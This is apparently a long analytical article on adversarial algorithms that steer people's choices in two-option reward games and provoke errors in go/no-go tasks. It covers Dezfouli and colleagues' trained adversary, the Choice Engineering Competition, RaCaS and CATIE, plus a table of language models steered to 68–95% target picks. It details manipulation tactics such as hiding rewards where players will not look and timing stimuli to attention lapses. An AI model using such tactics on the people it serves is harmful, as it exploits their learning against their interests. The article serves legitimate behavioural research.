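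In one game, the adversary began by rewarding the target in an unbroken run of trials. Early rewards may influence people especially strongly. In *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein analysed more than 200,000 choices in a repeated-choice experiment and found that the outcome of a person's first experience had a substantial and lasting effect on their later choices.

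An unbroken run of rewards, however, would use up the target's quota after trial 25, with three quarters of the game still to play. Once the simulated player had settled on the target, the adversary therefore switched to partial reinforcement, rewarding the target on only some trials. This hardly lowered the probability that the player would pick the target, and it saved rewards for later.

The same period was a good time for the adversary to "burn" the non-target payments, as Dezfouli and colleagues call it. The adversary assigns a payment to the non-target side on a trial when the player is very likely to pick the target, so the payment counts towards the quota but the player is unlikely to see it.

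The simulated player sometimes tried the other side anyway. The adversary then briefly assigned rewards to the target side more often, until the player returned to it.

In the second game, the simulated player tended to alternate between the two sides. After choosing the non-target side and getting nothing, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The adversary learned to use up a non-target reward on that next trial, when the player was unlikely to collect it.

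The following ten trials are an invented illustration, not data from an experiment. Each side pays three times.

| Trial | Target pays? | Other side pays? | Player picks | Player sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Target | Smile |
| 2 | Yes | No | Target | Smile |
| 3 | No | Yes | Target | Sad face |
| 4 | No | No | Other | Sad face |
| 5 | No | Yes | Target | Sad face |
| 6 | No | No | Target | Sad face |
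| 7 | No | No | Other | Sad face |
| 8 | Yes | No | Target | Smile |
| 9 | No | Yes | Target | Sad face |
| 10 | No | No | Target | Sad face |

Both sides pay on 30% of trials, but the player has been paid on three of eight target picks (37.5%) and on neither of two picks of the other side. The other side paid on trials 3, 5 and 9, when the player picked the target, and the player has no way of knowing this. A Q-learner with the settings used earlier (α = 0.3, β = 3) would end this sequence with a value of 0.21 for the target and zero for the other side, and would pick the target next with a probability of 65%. It would form this preference even though its learning works properly, because the adversary selected the evidence it learned from.

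Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured this effect in people, using a set of handwritten rules for the same game that produced a bias of 69.8%. On average, about three quarters of the payments their players found came from the target side. Some of that imbalance is automatic, because people who pick one side more often will find more of its payments. But the target side's share of the payments was larger than its share of the picks. Going by these averages, a target pick paid about a quarter more often than a non-target pick, a much smaller difference than in the table, where the non-target side never paid.

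Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe the process as a vicious circle. The less often people try the non-target side, the more payments the program can place there unnoticed, and the worse that side looks when they do try it. George and colleagues later analysed the trained adversary and found that it changed how players responded to unrewarded picks but did not significantly change how they responded to rewarded ones.

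### Exploration as a defence

Burning a reward works only when the player doesn't choose the option that holds it, so players who explore more should be harder to steer. A comparison with language models is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues had four language models play the same game, presented as a choice between two planets where a space explorer might find gold coins. They fitted a learner model to each language model's choices, then trained an adversary against that learner model.

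| Player | Target picks without an adversary | Target picks with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 usually settled on one planet soon after it paid and then rarely left it, so their adversaries could assign payments to the other planet with little risk that the model would collect them. GPT-3.5 still switched occasionally, particularly after several trials without a coin, and it chose the target planet far less often than the other models. People switched after an unrewarded pick more often than any of the four models, and they chose the target 70% of the time, which is close to the figure for GPT-3.5. All four models are old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

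Without an adversary, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 chose one planet almost exclusively in each game, but the planet varied between games, so their middling averages hide strong preferences within single games. An even split in a group of human players could also hide strong preferences within single games.

Exploring also seems to help players earn more. Among the people who faced the hand-written rules of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, those who split their choices fairly evenly (between 40% and 60% on the target) found 28 payments on average, while the rest found 24.6. The comparison doesn't prove that exploring caused the higher earnings, since people who happened to find payments on both sides had more reason to keep trying both. The rest also lost little, since a player who chose at random on every trial would expect to find 25 payments, and each was worth a cent.

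### What happens when the adversaries change places

The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on Q-learners played quite differently from the one trained on people. In the first half of the game, it assigned only a few rewards to the target option and none to the other, which was enough to keep the probability of the Q-learner choosing the target at around 70 to 80%. Towards the end, it assigned the non-target rewards when the Q-learner was more likely than not to choose the target, so that it would probably miss them. It also rewarded the target more often to offset any non-target rewards the Q-learner did find.

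The Q-learning formula helps to explain why so few rewards were enough. If both values start at zero, each unrewarded pick of the target multiplies its value by 1 − α. The value shrinks but never falls below zero, while the value of a side that has never been rewarded stays at zero. The Q-learner therefore keeps favouring the target, though more and more weakly, until it finds a reward on the other side. Healthy participants in the snack experiment tended to try the other side more often after a long run on the target, but nothing in the formula makes the Q-learner do this.

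The researchers then had each adversary play against the other's opponent. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that the opponents in this test were the fitted networks, so every figure in the table comes from simulation.

| Adversary trained on | Bias against the network fitted to Q-learners | Bias against the network fitted to people |
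|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

The adversary designed for Q-learners moved the human network 8.1 points from an even split, while the other adversary moved it 26.4 points. The two should have been roughly interchangeable if people learned as these Q-learners do. Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar with two formal models of choice, a Q-learner and a model called CATIE. The program they trained to steer a Q-learner biased it to 70%, while the program they trained to steer CATIE biased the Q-learner to only 52%.

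Steering people's choices is a demanding test of a model. Q-learning may predict many ordinary choices, because people tend to favour the side that has rewarded them. But an adversary also depends on the model to predict correctly when a player will try the other side and what the player will do after a long run without rewards. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) proposes comparing models by how well they steer choices, as an alternative to the usual statistical comparisons of how well they fit recorded choices.

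The swap test falls short of refuting Q-learning. No real person played against the Q-learning adversary, so the 58.1% is only a prediction about people, from a network whose other prediction was 6.4 points too high. The test also used a single group of Q-learners, with parameter values taken from Dan and Loewenstein, and other values might have produced an adversary that did better against the human network. Part of the drop may also have come from poor information. The human network had ten units and the Q-learning network five, so each adversary presumably had to keep using its own network to interpret the choices of an unfamiliar opponent.

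Some of the differences between people and Q-learners can't be removed by choosing better parameter values. In Q-learning, a reward always makes the player more likely to repeat the pick. But in the snack experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues found that both healthy people and patients with unipolar depression were more likely to switch buttons after a reward than after none. A recurrent network reproduced this pattern and predicted choices better than Q-learning did, even when Q-learning was given an added tendency to repeat picks. It is less clear that people also switch after a reward in the two-option game, because the better button in the snack experiment could change from one 40-second block to the next, which may have given people a reason to keep checking the other one.

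## The Choice Engineering Competition: fitted models against hand-written rules

A designer can also write a reward schedule from what psychologists know about habits and first impressions, without modelling the player. Dan and Loewenstein announced an academic competition in 2019 to find out which approach steers people better. It used the two-option game and set choice architects, who rely on psychological principles, against choice engineers, who rely on numerical models.

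An architect who knows about the primacy effect, the extra weight people give to early experiences, will place target payments early but still has to guess how many to save for later. An engineer can use a fitted model to calculate that number, if the model is right.

### What the simulations showed

The table collects results from the simulations that Dan and Loewenstein ran on Q-learners before inviting entries. The figures are the percentage of trials on which the Q-learners picked the target. CATIE, a rival model of human choice, was the wrong model for these simulated players.

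| Basis of the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb (primacy) | 55% | – |
| Q-learning, the right model | 64% | 70% |
| CATIE, the wrong model | 53% | 52% |

The Q-learner from the earlier examples (α = 0.3, β = 3) illustrates why the rule of thumb, which puts all the target payments first and all the others last, gains so little. After a long run of payments on the target, the player picks that side about 95% of the time. Then neither side pays for 50 trials. Five unrewarded picks of the target lower the probability of choosing it to 62%, and ten lower it to 52%, so the player chooses almost at random for most of the middle of the game. In the last 25 trials only the other side pays, and the player comes to prefer it about as strongly as it once preferred the target. The net gain comes from the few trials in the middle before the old preference fades.

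A good static schedule avoids this waste, but it must be the same for everyone. A dynamic program can adjust to differences between players and to chance in each player's picks. It could also reproduce any static schedule by ignoring the player, so if the model is right, the best dynamic program can't be worse than the best static one. Here, reacting to the player added another 6 points.

When the model was wrong, both engineered schedules did slightly worse than the rule of thumb. Engineers could therefore beat architects with human players only if an existing model was close enough to how people choose.

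### How the competition worked

Entrants in the static track submitted a list of payments. Entrants in the dynamic track submitted a program that, before each trial, received the player's past choices and the past payments and then assigned the next payments. All entrants had to explain the model or principles behind their design. Under the rules on the competition website, the organisers could screen entries if there were too many, but would try to keep a variety of approaches.

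The organisers also published data for engineers to fit their models to. According to *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)*, 400 people had played under the competition's rules, with 20 people assigned to each of 20 random schedules. Twenty people are too few to rank a schedule precisely, but the 400 people made 40,000 choices in total, which is plenty for fitting a model with a few parameters.

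In the competition, 3,521 people recruited through Mechanical Turk each played against one entry. The organisers assigned players to entries using successive rejects, a method that *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) proposed for finding the best of several uncertain options with a limited number of tries. Every entry first got the same number of players. The organisers then dropped the entry with the lowest average bias, gave the remaining ones more players, and repeated this until one was left.

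If there are K entries, the number of players that each surviving entry has had by the end of round k is roughly proportional to

1 / (K + 1 − k).

With four entries and 950 players, the first entry eliminated would have had about 150 players, the second about 200, and the last two about 300 each. Audibert and colleagues showed that the expected shortfall from choosing the wrong option falls exponentially with the number of tries, at close to the best possible rate.

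The method suits a contest, where only the winner matters. It is less suited to comparing architects with engineers as groups, because its estimates are least precise for the weakest entries, and an entry that happens to draw unresponsive players in an early round doesn't get a second chance.

### The CATIE model

CATIE stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration. Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev developed it to explain some facts about human learning that models like Q-learning get wrong. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect of rare events*, studied how people react when a risky option that seldom pays off does pay off. People are fairly likely to take the risk again on the next trial, but the probability that they do so drops to its lowest point on the trial after that. It then climbs for about 15 trials before falling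 again. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes the same pattern with slightly different timing, with the low point three trials after the rare outcome and the peak 11 to 16 trials after it.

Q-learning can't produce this wave from a single reward, because the reward raises the option's value immediately and later unrewarded choices can only lower it.

The contingent average is CATIE's main departure from Q-learning. Instead of keeping one running value for each option, the player looks at the last few outcomes, recalls earlier occasions when the same sequence had just occurred, and picks the option that did best on those occasions. Suppose someone has stayed with one side and seen these results, with 1 for a payment:

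0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

A Q-learner with α = 0.3 and a starting value of zero now values that side at 0.20, about half its value just after the second payment. A player who uses the contingent average of the last two outcomes recalls that a payment followed both earlier runs of two blanks, and so expects a payment now. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, which describes a forerunner of CATIE, reports that following sequences in this way works better than relying on the most recent results in many kinds of changing environment.

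The trend mechanism lets the simulated player choose based on whether an option's recent outcomes have been getting better or worse, instead of going by the sequence. Inertia is a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of how it turned out. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* notes that CATIE, with mechanisms such as inertia, explains the same findings as an earlier account but requires less working memory.

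In CATIE, a player who explores tries an option without reason to think it is currently the better one. Exploration is more likely after a surprise, even a pleasant one. Nevo and Erev (2012) found in *On Surprise, Change, and the Effect of Recent Outcomes* that people became less likely to repeat a choice after it paid surprisingly well. The participants in the snack experiment who switched buttons more often after a reward may have been doing something similar.

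Plonsky and Erev also draw on the hot stove effect, named after the cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. People avoid an option that has given them bad results, so they never learn whether it has improved. The two-option game is well suited to producing this effect because players see only the result of the option they pick.

Before the competition's results came out, CATIE had already outperformed the leading models on data from a 2010 tournament in which researchers competed to predict people's choices.

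### A narrow win in the static track

A schedule based on CATIE won the static track. Hebrew University's press release on the results, *Beyond intuition* (2025), says the schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, call the result a proof of concept that quantitative models are ready for use in engineering behaviour.

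Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered both tracks and later compared their dynamic programs with the top static schedule. Their test statistics imply that about 600 people played the top schedule and picked the target on between 64% and 65% of trials.

Their own best static schedule, written by hand, came very close to this. *Behind RaCaS*, a blog post by a member of the team, puts it at roughly 64%, not significantly different from the winner. The team clustered target payments early in the game and left many of the others until the end. They also placed payments on the non-target side just after target payments, on the theory that people rarely switch immediately after being paid. They called this "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The wavy recency effect lends the idea some support, since people are fairly likely to repeat a successful choice on the next trial.

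The university's statement and the team's can both be true if the university was comparing the CATIE schedule with the intuitive entries as a group. The top two schedules probably performed about equally well. Successive rejects gives the last two entries equal numbers of players, so the runner-up should also have had about 600. Players' biases under the top schedule appear to have varied with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a difference in average bias between two groups of 600 would be statistically significant only if it exceeded about 1.2 points.

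In the static track, a good model did at least as well as the best intuition and better than a poorer model. This is a real achievement for CATIE, given how badly the wrong model did in the simulations, but it is weaker support for the claim that models beat intuition in general.

### RaCaS: a pattern that stretches

The hand-written dynamic rules of Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, called RaCaS for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", produced the highest bias in the competition. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came from testing static schedules on colleagues in the laboratory, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. The designers began to suspect that people enjoyed both the payments and the feeling of understanding the pattern.

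RaCaS therefore pays the target side at regular intervals, which depend on how far the game has got.

| Stage | Trials | Target payments for a player who stays with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–11 | Every second pick |
| 1 | 12–25 | Every third pick |
| 2 | 26–40 | Every fourth pick |
| 3 | 41–60 | Every fifth pick |
| 4 | 61–80 | Every fourth pick |
| 5 | 81–100 | Every third pick |

The intervals are short at first so that players notice the pattern quickly. They then lengthen, which uses up the payments more slowly and gives players a slightly new pattern to discover every 10 to 20 trials. A player who followed the intervals in the table without ever leaving the target would receive the last of the 25 target payments at around trial 87.

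The "stick" is the loss of target payments when the player tries the other side. The program stops the sequence of payments and starts it again only after the player has gone back to picking the target consistently. If a player makes ten picks in a row without a payment, the program switches to an easier version of the sequence to win the player back.

RaCaS still has to place 25 payments on the non-target side. It puts them on trials where the target also pays, when a player who has worked out the pattern expects the target to pay and has little reason to choose the other side. Any left over go into the final trials.

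The team entered two slightly different versions. Players picked the target on 70.4% of trials with one and 69.2% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average over all 262 players was 69.8%, and the rate rose during most of the game. Some players were much easier to steer than others. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 points, so if players' rates roughly followed a bell curve, about one player in eight picked the target less than half the time.

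### What RaCaS cost the players

The players tried to earn as much as they could by attending to the pattern of payments, but under RaCaS they averaged about 25.4, not significantly more than the 25 expected from picking at random.

Players who faced the other entries found 30.6 payments on average if they split their picks fairly evenly, and 28.6 if they didn't. RaCaS players found roughly three to five fewer, which cost them a few cents. A player can beat chance by following clusters of payments from one side to the other. RaCaS made this difficult by hiding most of the non-target payments until late in the game.

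Those late payments were a weakness in the design, because a player still willing to try the non-target side in the last few trials could find many of them. The more strongly a player favoured either side, the fewer payments they tended to find (a correlation of −0.35). Players also picked the target side faster than the non-target side, and the size of this difference was related to how biased they were. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues read this as a further sign that attraction to the pattern had reduced exploration, though people may simply be quicker at making a choice they have already made many times.

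### Did the regularity do it?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the success of RaCaS as evidence for their view of regularity, and as a sign that models based only on reward learning may be incomplete. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of regularity, because RaCaS also rewards the target often at the start and less often later, hides the non-target rewards, and withholds rewards from players who stray. The neural-network adversary learned most of these tactics without a built-in assumption that people like patterns.

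The team acknowledge that they can't tell whether players liked predicting the payments, liked feeling in control of them, or wanted to avoid the uncertainty of the other side. They propose asking players how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern. They also propose comparing programs that differ in how regular their payments are. A good first comparison would be between RaCaS and a version that shuffles the intervals between target payments but keeps the same average. If the bias stayed near 70% in the shuffled version, regularity would not be the explanation.

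CATIE also complicates the argument, because its contingent average finds patterns in rewards. In stage 1 of RaCaS, it would soon predict a payment after two blanks. A model of reward learning can therefore be sensitive to regular sequences without assigning any value to regularity itself. But CATIE's simulated players use patterns only to predict payments. If people would give up payments to keep a pattern going, as Shani-Narkiss and colleagues believe, then CATIE also fails to capture that preference.

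### Comparing like with like

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein describe choice engineering in their abstract as the most successful method for shaping behaviour in their task. RaCaS had the highest bias of any entry, so this claim is too broad unless it refers only to the static track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue from RaCaS's win that designers can turn qualitative insight into effective programs. The win supports that, but RaCaS's lead over CATIE is weak evidence about the value of insight compared with modelling, because RaCaS could react to players and the CATIE schedule could not.

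That lead was about 5 points. In the simulations with Q-learners, reacting to the player added 6 points without any change of model, so the freedom to react could account for the whole lead. The team's own entries fit this explanation, rising from about 64% with a hand-written static schedule to 69.8% with a hand-written dynamic program, although the team also introduced the idea of regularity after the first entry.

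RaCaS's win over the other dynamic entries is better evidence for qualitative insight, since those programs could also react. But it doesn't show that insight beats the best available model, because the other dynamic entries may have used poor models.

Each conclusion came from a group that had a reason to emphasise the comparison its own approach had won. The organisers had offered the winners co-authorship of the paper on the results, and Plonsky, who helped to create CATIE, is one of that paper's three authors. The designers of RaCaS wrote the paper that favours qualitative insight. These connections do not make the data less reliable.

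The neural-network adversary's 70% doesn't show whether a dynamic program trained on a fitted model of people does better or worse than RaCaS, although the two scores are about equal. Dezfouli and colleagues ran their own experiment with 157 people, who saw smiling and sad faces, and nobody assigned players at random between the two programs. The samples would be too small to settle the question even if the two groups of players had been alike. If the adversary's players varied as much as RaCaS's did, the results would be compatible with a true difference of about 3 points in either direction.

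A fair test would randomly assign new players from a single pool to RaCaS, a dynamic program trained on CATIE, or one trained on a recurrent network. If the players varied as much as RaCaS's did, each program would need about 500 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Having several teams work on each approach would be better still, because a single entry may win through its designers' skill. The teams should also have the same opportunity to try their designs on people beforehand. The RaCaS team adjusted the lengths of their stages after informal tests on colleagues, which is a kind of fitting even without a formula.

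### Steering as a test of models

The competition's second purpose was to compare models of the mind by how well they steer people. Models are usually compared by how well they fit recorded choices, and Dan and Loewenstein see two problems with this. A more complex model can fit better just because it is more flexible, and there is no agreed way to correct for that. The data also tend to come from a narrow range of conditions. In a steering contest, complexity improves a model's result only if it helps to change what people do, and each model is tested on the unusual sequences its own designers chose.

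In the static track, this test favoured CATIE over Q-learning. The 2010 tournament data had also favoured CATIE, so the steering and prediction results agree here. A difference in bias also has a practical meaning that a small improvement in fit lacks, because it is a difference in how many times people pick the target.

Steering has its own drawbacks as a test. A schedule's success depends on the designer's search as well as on the model. There are too many possible static schedules to try them all, so a team with a mediocre model and a thorough search may beat a team with a better model and a poor search. The test also needs hundreds of players to produce one reasonably precise number. Finally, the hand-written schedule that reached 64% had no numerical model behind it, so a high bias doesn't prove that the model behind a schedule is correct.

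Researchers could reduce these problems by using every entry to test every model. They would run simulated Q-learners and CATIE players through each submitted schedule and program, and compare the predicted biases with those of the people who played them. The result would not depend on who had searched best, and the competition's data are public, so they would need no new players. RaCaS would be especially informative, because its designers started from a principle that neither model contains. If a model predicted a bias near 70% for RaCaS without being adjusted to fit it, that would weaken the case that reward learning leaves out something important.

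## Response inhibition: arranging stimuli so that people make errors

In the go/no-go task, the adversary has to get people to do something they are trying not to do, whereas in the two-option game it only has to shift a preference, because neither option is wrong.

Dezfouli and colleagues showed each player 350 shapes, of which 315 were "go" shapes, such as an orange circle, and 35 were "no-go" shapes, such as a blue triangle. (One sentence of their paper mistakenly gives the no-go share as 90%.) The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes. It gave no rewards and was open-loop, meaning that it received no information about whether the player had pressed.

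A player who presses at a no-go shape makes a commission error, and one who fails to press at a go shape makes an omission error. The adversary's objective counted both.

The task is hard because the no-go shapes are rare. When the two kinds of shape are about equally common, people make very few commission errors, according to a task description by Science of Behavior Change (2017), a research programme on self-regulation. They seem to treat each shape as a simple choice between two responses, and they don't develop a habit of pressing.

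The pace of the trials also matters. Wessel (2018), in *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands in different variants*, recorded the brain's electrical activity during four versions of the task. He looked for signs that people had begun to prepare a press on no-go trials where they held back. Only fast versions with rare no-go trials reliably produced these signs. Activity linked to stopping was 75% weaker in slow versions with equal numbers of go and no-go trials. About 40% of the studies in Wessel's literature survey had used equal numbers, so much of the research with this task may hardly have tested inhibition. The version that Dezfouli and colleagues used was fast and had rare no-go shapes, so it should have tested inhibition.

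### About two extra errors per player

The researchers compared 139 people who saw the adversary's order with the 770 whose play in random order had trained the learner model.

| | Random order | Adversary's order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 770 | 139 | |
| Average errors per player | 9.5 | 11.7 | 2.2 |
| Errors per trial | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.6 points |
| Errors per no-go trial, if every error was a commission error | 27% | 33% | 6 points |

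Players facing the adversary made 23% more errors, but they still responded correctly to almost 97% of the shapes. Even if nobody missed a go shape, as assumed in the bottom row, the shift is much smaller than the 20 points in the two-option game. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the increase in errors may seem modest, but argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a minimal task. That seems fair, since the adversary controls only the order of the shapes and gets no feedback.

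The adversary's effect on any one person is still small. Someone who presses at 27% of no-go shapes on average will vary by about 2.6 errors from session to session by chance alone, so the effect would not be noticeable in a single player's score and shows up only in the average of many players.

The difference between the averages is unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). With groups of this size, such a P value implies a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. A much smaller experiment could easily have missed a difference close to 0.3 standard deviations. *Exploring power in response inhibition tasks using the bootstrap* (2025) reports that comparisons between groups with 150 participants in total generally had less than a 55% chance of detecting small-to-medium effects.

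### Why the no-go shapes came late

The adversary spread the no-go shapes over the whole session but put more of them towards the end. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest it did this because, in the random-order data, people were more likely to press wrongly at a no-go shape later in the session.

Write e(t) for the probability that a player presses wrongly if trial t is a no-go trial. Then

expected commission errors = Σ e(t), summed over the 35 no-go trials.

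Because e(t) depends on the order of the shapes, putting all 35 no-go shapes at the very end isn't necessarily the best plan, as it would be if e(t) rose steadily whatever the order. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that players facing a burst of no-go shapes would need to stay alert for only a short time, which would probably reduce their errors. Wessel's results suggest another problem with bunching. If all 35 no-go shapes fell within the last 70 trials, half of those shapes would be no-go, and an even mix gives people little reason to keep a press ready.

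The adversary had to balance these effects using the learner model's predictions. The researchers had fitted that model to random orders, which would have contained brief clusters of no-go shapes but nothing close to 35 in 70 trials. The model's prediction for extreme bunching was therefore an extrapolation, and the researchers did not test a bunched order on people.

If e(t) climbed evenly from 20% at the start of the session to 34% at the end, a random order would produce about 9.5 commission errors, and spreading all 35 no-go shapes over the second half would produce 10.7. Late placement by itself would therefore add only 1.2 errors. For it to add 2.2, e(t) would have to climb by about 25 percentage points over the session. The adversary's actual order was less lopsided than this, so it would need an even steeper climb.

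Errors could climb that steeply in a tedious online task. If they didn't, either the order did more than move the no-go shapes to a time when people were already doing badly, perhaps because a long early stretch with few no-go shapes made pressing more automatic, or part of the 2.2 errors had nothing to do with the adversary.

### Exclusions and missing comparisons

The researchers recruited the second group only after training the adversary, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random. As in the two-option game, the people in the two groups may have differed in ways that widened or narrowed the gap in errors.

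The study excluded people who made 32 or more errors. This kept roughly the best three quarters of the random-order group, so the researchers presumably started with about 1,030 people. The rule makes some sense as a check on effort, because a person who pressed at every shape without looking would make 35 errors. But it also complicates the results, because it selects players by the outcome that the adversary was trying to change.

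Using the same cut-off for both groups doesn't remove the problem. A player who would have made 30 errors with the stimuli in random order might make 32 under the adversary. The rule drops this player, so the two extra errors aren't counted in the adversary's effect. The exclusions would therefore tend to make the effect look smaller than it was if the groups were otherwise alike, but the bias could go either way if they weren't. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report how many people the rule removed from the adversary's group.

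A safer rule would exclude people only for missing go shapes. *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely* (Bedi, Russell and Helton, 2024) used this rule in a similar task, keeping everyone who missed fewer than 25% of the stimuli that called for a response. Reporting the result with nobody excluded would also have helped.

Dezfouli and colleagues also did not test a hand-written "late no-go" order. The adversary's only inputs were the trial number and the counts of each shape, so its strategy is a rule that turns two numbers into a probability. A designer who knew that people get worse with time could write a similar rule in one line, such as raising the chance of a no-go shape from 5% at the start to 15% at the end. If that rule also produced 11.7 errors, the neural networks would have added only the discovery that no-go shapes cause more errors when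 they come late, which the random-order data already showed. Randomly assigning new players to a random order, the hand-written order or the trained order would settle this.

Stimulus orders designed by hand can greatly increase errors on a single trial. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 395 students did the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), a go/no-go task where people press a key for every digit except 3. The digits repeated in order from 0 to 9, so the students could predict each 3. When the 160th and last digit was a 3 in its proper place, 22% of students pressed the key. When a 3 appeared where they expected a different digit, 80% did.

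This is strong evidence that order alone can cause errors, since the researchers assigned students to the versions at random. But people make few errors while the pattern holds, so for an adversary with a fixed number of no-go shapes, setting up such a surprise might reduce the total number of errors over a whole session.

The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built would have had little chance of discovering the trick in any case. Its learner model was trained only on people's responses to random orders, so it could not have learned how strongly people come to rely on a pattern or what they do when it breaks.

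### What a wrong press means

Psychologists disagree about why people press at no-go stimuli. One view is that their attention has drifted and they haven't properly taken in what is on the screen (perceptual decoupling). Another is that they see the stimulus well enough but have become so ready to press that they do it anyway. A player who favours speed over accuracy would make the same mistake.

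Bedi and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 78 people and the SART. Each digit appeared for 50 milliseconds before a pattern covered it, so nobody could look at it again. Some participants responded at once, while others had to wait until 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared. Waiting cut commission errors from 38% of no-go trials to 26%. It should not have helped if people pressed wrongly because they had missed the digit.

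The researchers analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two stimuli apart from how willing they are to respond. Let H be the share of go trials on which a person presses and F the share of no-go trials on which they press. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the person distinguishes the stimuli better, and a lower c means they are readier to press. The delay clearly raised c but did not significantly change d′. In another condition, people had to press only for the digit 3. Commission errors fell below 1% with the same brief displays, so people could evidently see the digits.

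That is good evidence that readiness to press causes many of the errors, but it doesn't rule out lapses of attention. Each group had only about 20 people, and the statistical evidence that d′ stayed the same was weak. Constant pressing may also make attention drift, in which case people would see the digits better in the reversed task because it is less monotonous.

*Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely*, a reply by Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025), cites two older experiments. In one, the brain's response to the stimulus was weaker when people made commission errors and when they reported that their minds were wandering. In the other, people remembered the colours of the shapes less well after an error on a rare trial than after a correct response. Shelat and Giesbrecht accept that commission errors can have other causes, so the dispute is mostly about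 how common lapses are.

Some of the evidence for lapses comes from asking people what they were thinking about, and the experiment with the misplaced 3 suggests that their answers may be unreliable. Students who were shown the 3 reported more off-task thinking than students who saw the go digit they expected (49 against 40 on a 100-point scale), although both groups had done the same task until then. Some of them probably inferred from their mistake that they hadn't been concentrating. Response speed predicted errors better. Students who pressed at the misplaced 3 had taken 263 milliseconds to respond to the digit before it, compared with 421 for those who held back.

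Lapses of attention and failures of inhibition may also overlap. Jana and Aron (2022), in *Mind Wandering Impedes Response Inhibition*, conclude that mind wandering interferes with triggering the stopping process. A person whose attention has drifted might then fail to stop a response even though their ability to stop is intact.

The late-weighted order would work under any of these accounts, since people may become more distracted, more inclined to press or more impatient during the session. The averages of 11.7 and 9.5 combine commission and omission errors and include no response times. They are evidence that the order of the shapes affects how many mistakes people make, but they don't establish that the adversary found a weakness in inhibition specifically. Separate figures for H and F would at least show whether the adversary lowered d′ or c.

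Commission errors are a fairly consistent measure, whatever it is they measure. *The reliability paradox*, a comparison of several common laboratory tasks, reports a test-retest reliability of 0.76 for them in both of the studies that included go/no-go, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between sessions. That was better than most of the measures tested, but below the 0.8 that researchers usually require for clinical use. Precise scores for individuals may take far more testing. The Beckman Institute's *Beckman researchers advance individual measures of inhibitory control to improve assessment precision* (2025) estimates that they require about 1,000 trials per person, although that figure comes mainly from tasks such as naming the ink colour of a mismatched colour word. Researchers would need such precision to find out which players are easiest to influence, but not to estimate an adversary's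 average effect.

*Inhibition in motion* describes a version of the go/no-go task in which 23 people responded by moving a mouse, so the researchers could record how far and how fast the hand travelled before it stopped. Reliability on no-go trials ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. In an adversarial experiment, these measurements could reveal near misses that a count of errors leaves out.

### Choosing the moment for each player

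A closed-loop version of the adversary could wait until a particular player was responding carelessly and then present a no-go shape. This requires a player's recent behaviour to reveal something about their current state, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, 70 people did a go/no-go task several times a day. In that study and a smaller pilot, 16% to 37% of the variation in error rates and response times reflected the person's state on that occasion. However, an adversary would need to detect changes over seconds rather than hours.

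Researchers have already built closed-loop tasks of this kind using hand-written rules. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, people sorted pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes, one much rarer than the other. The program kept a running average of each person's response times. When the average of the last three fell more than one standard deviation below the running average, the program showed a picture from the rare category. For comparison, it also showed one when the person was unusually slow.

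People are more likely to make errors on rare pictures that appear while they are responding quickly, which is the effect a closed-loop adversary would need. However, the experiment was about memory, and people later recognised fewer of the pictures that had appeared while they were responding quickly. It was also not quite a go/no-go task, because the rare pictures required a different key rather than no response.

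The same method can help people avoid errors. In *Value-driven attentional capture prevents commission errors in real time*, Shelat and Giesbrecht used response times to choose when to insert coloured distractors into a sustained attention task. Participants had earned rewards for some of the colours during earlier training. The distractors improved accuracy on the rare trials, perhaps by drawing attention back to the task, though the benefit of the reward-linked colours faded over successive blocks.

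No published study appears to have trained a closed-loop adversary on recorded play and tested it on people in a go/no-go task. Simply giving the existing adversary access to the learner model's state would probably gain little. That model receives the player's last action but not the response time, and on nine trials out of ten almost everyone presses. Its estimate of a player's state would therefore change noticeably only after a rare error. Designers would need to add response times to the training data and the model's inputs. They would also have to run the learner model alongside the adversary in the player's browser, which should be manageable for a network with eight units.

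## Social decisions: a machine trustee in a repeated investment game

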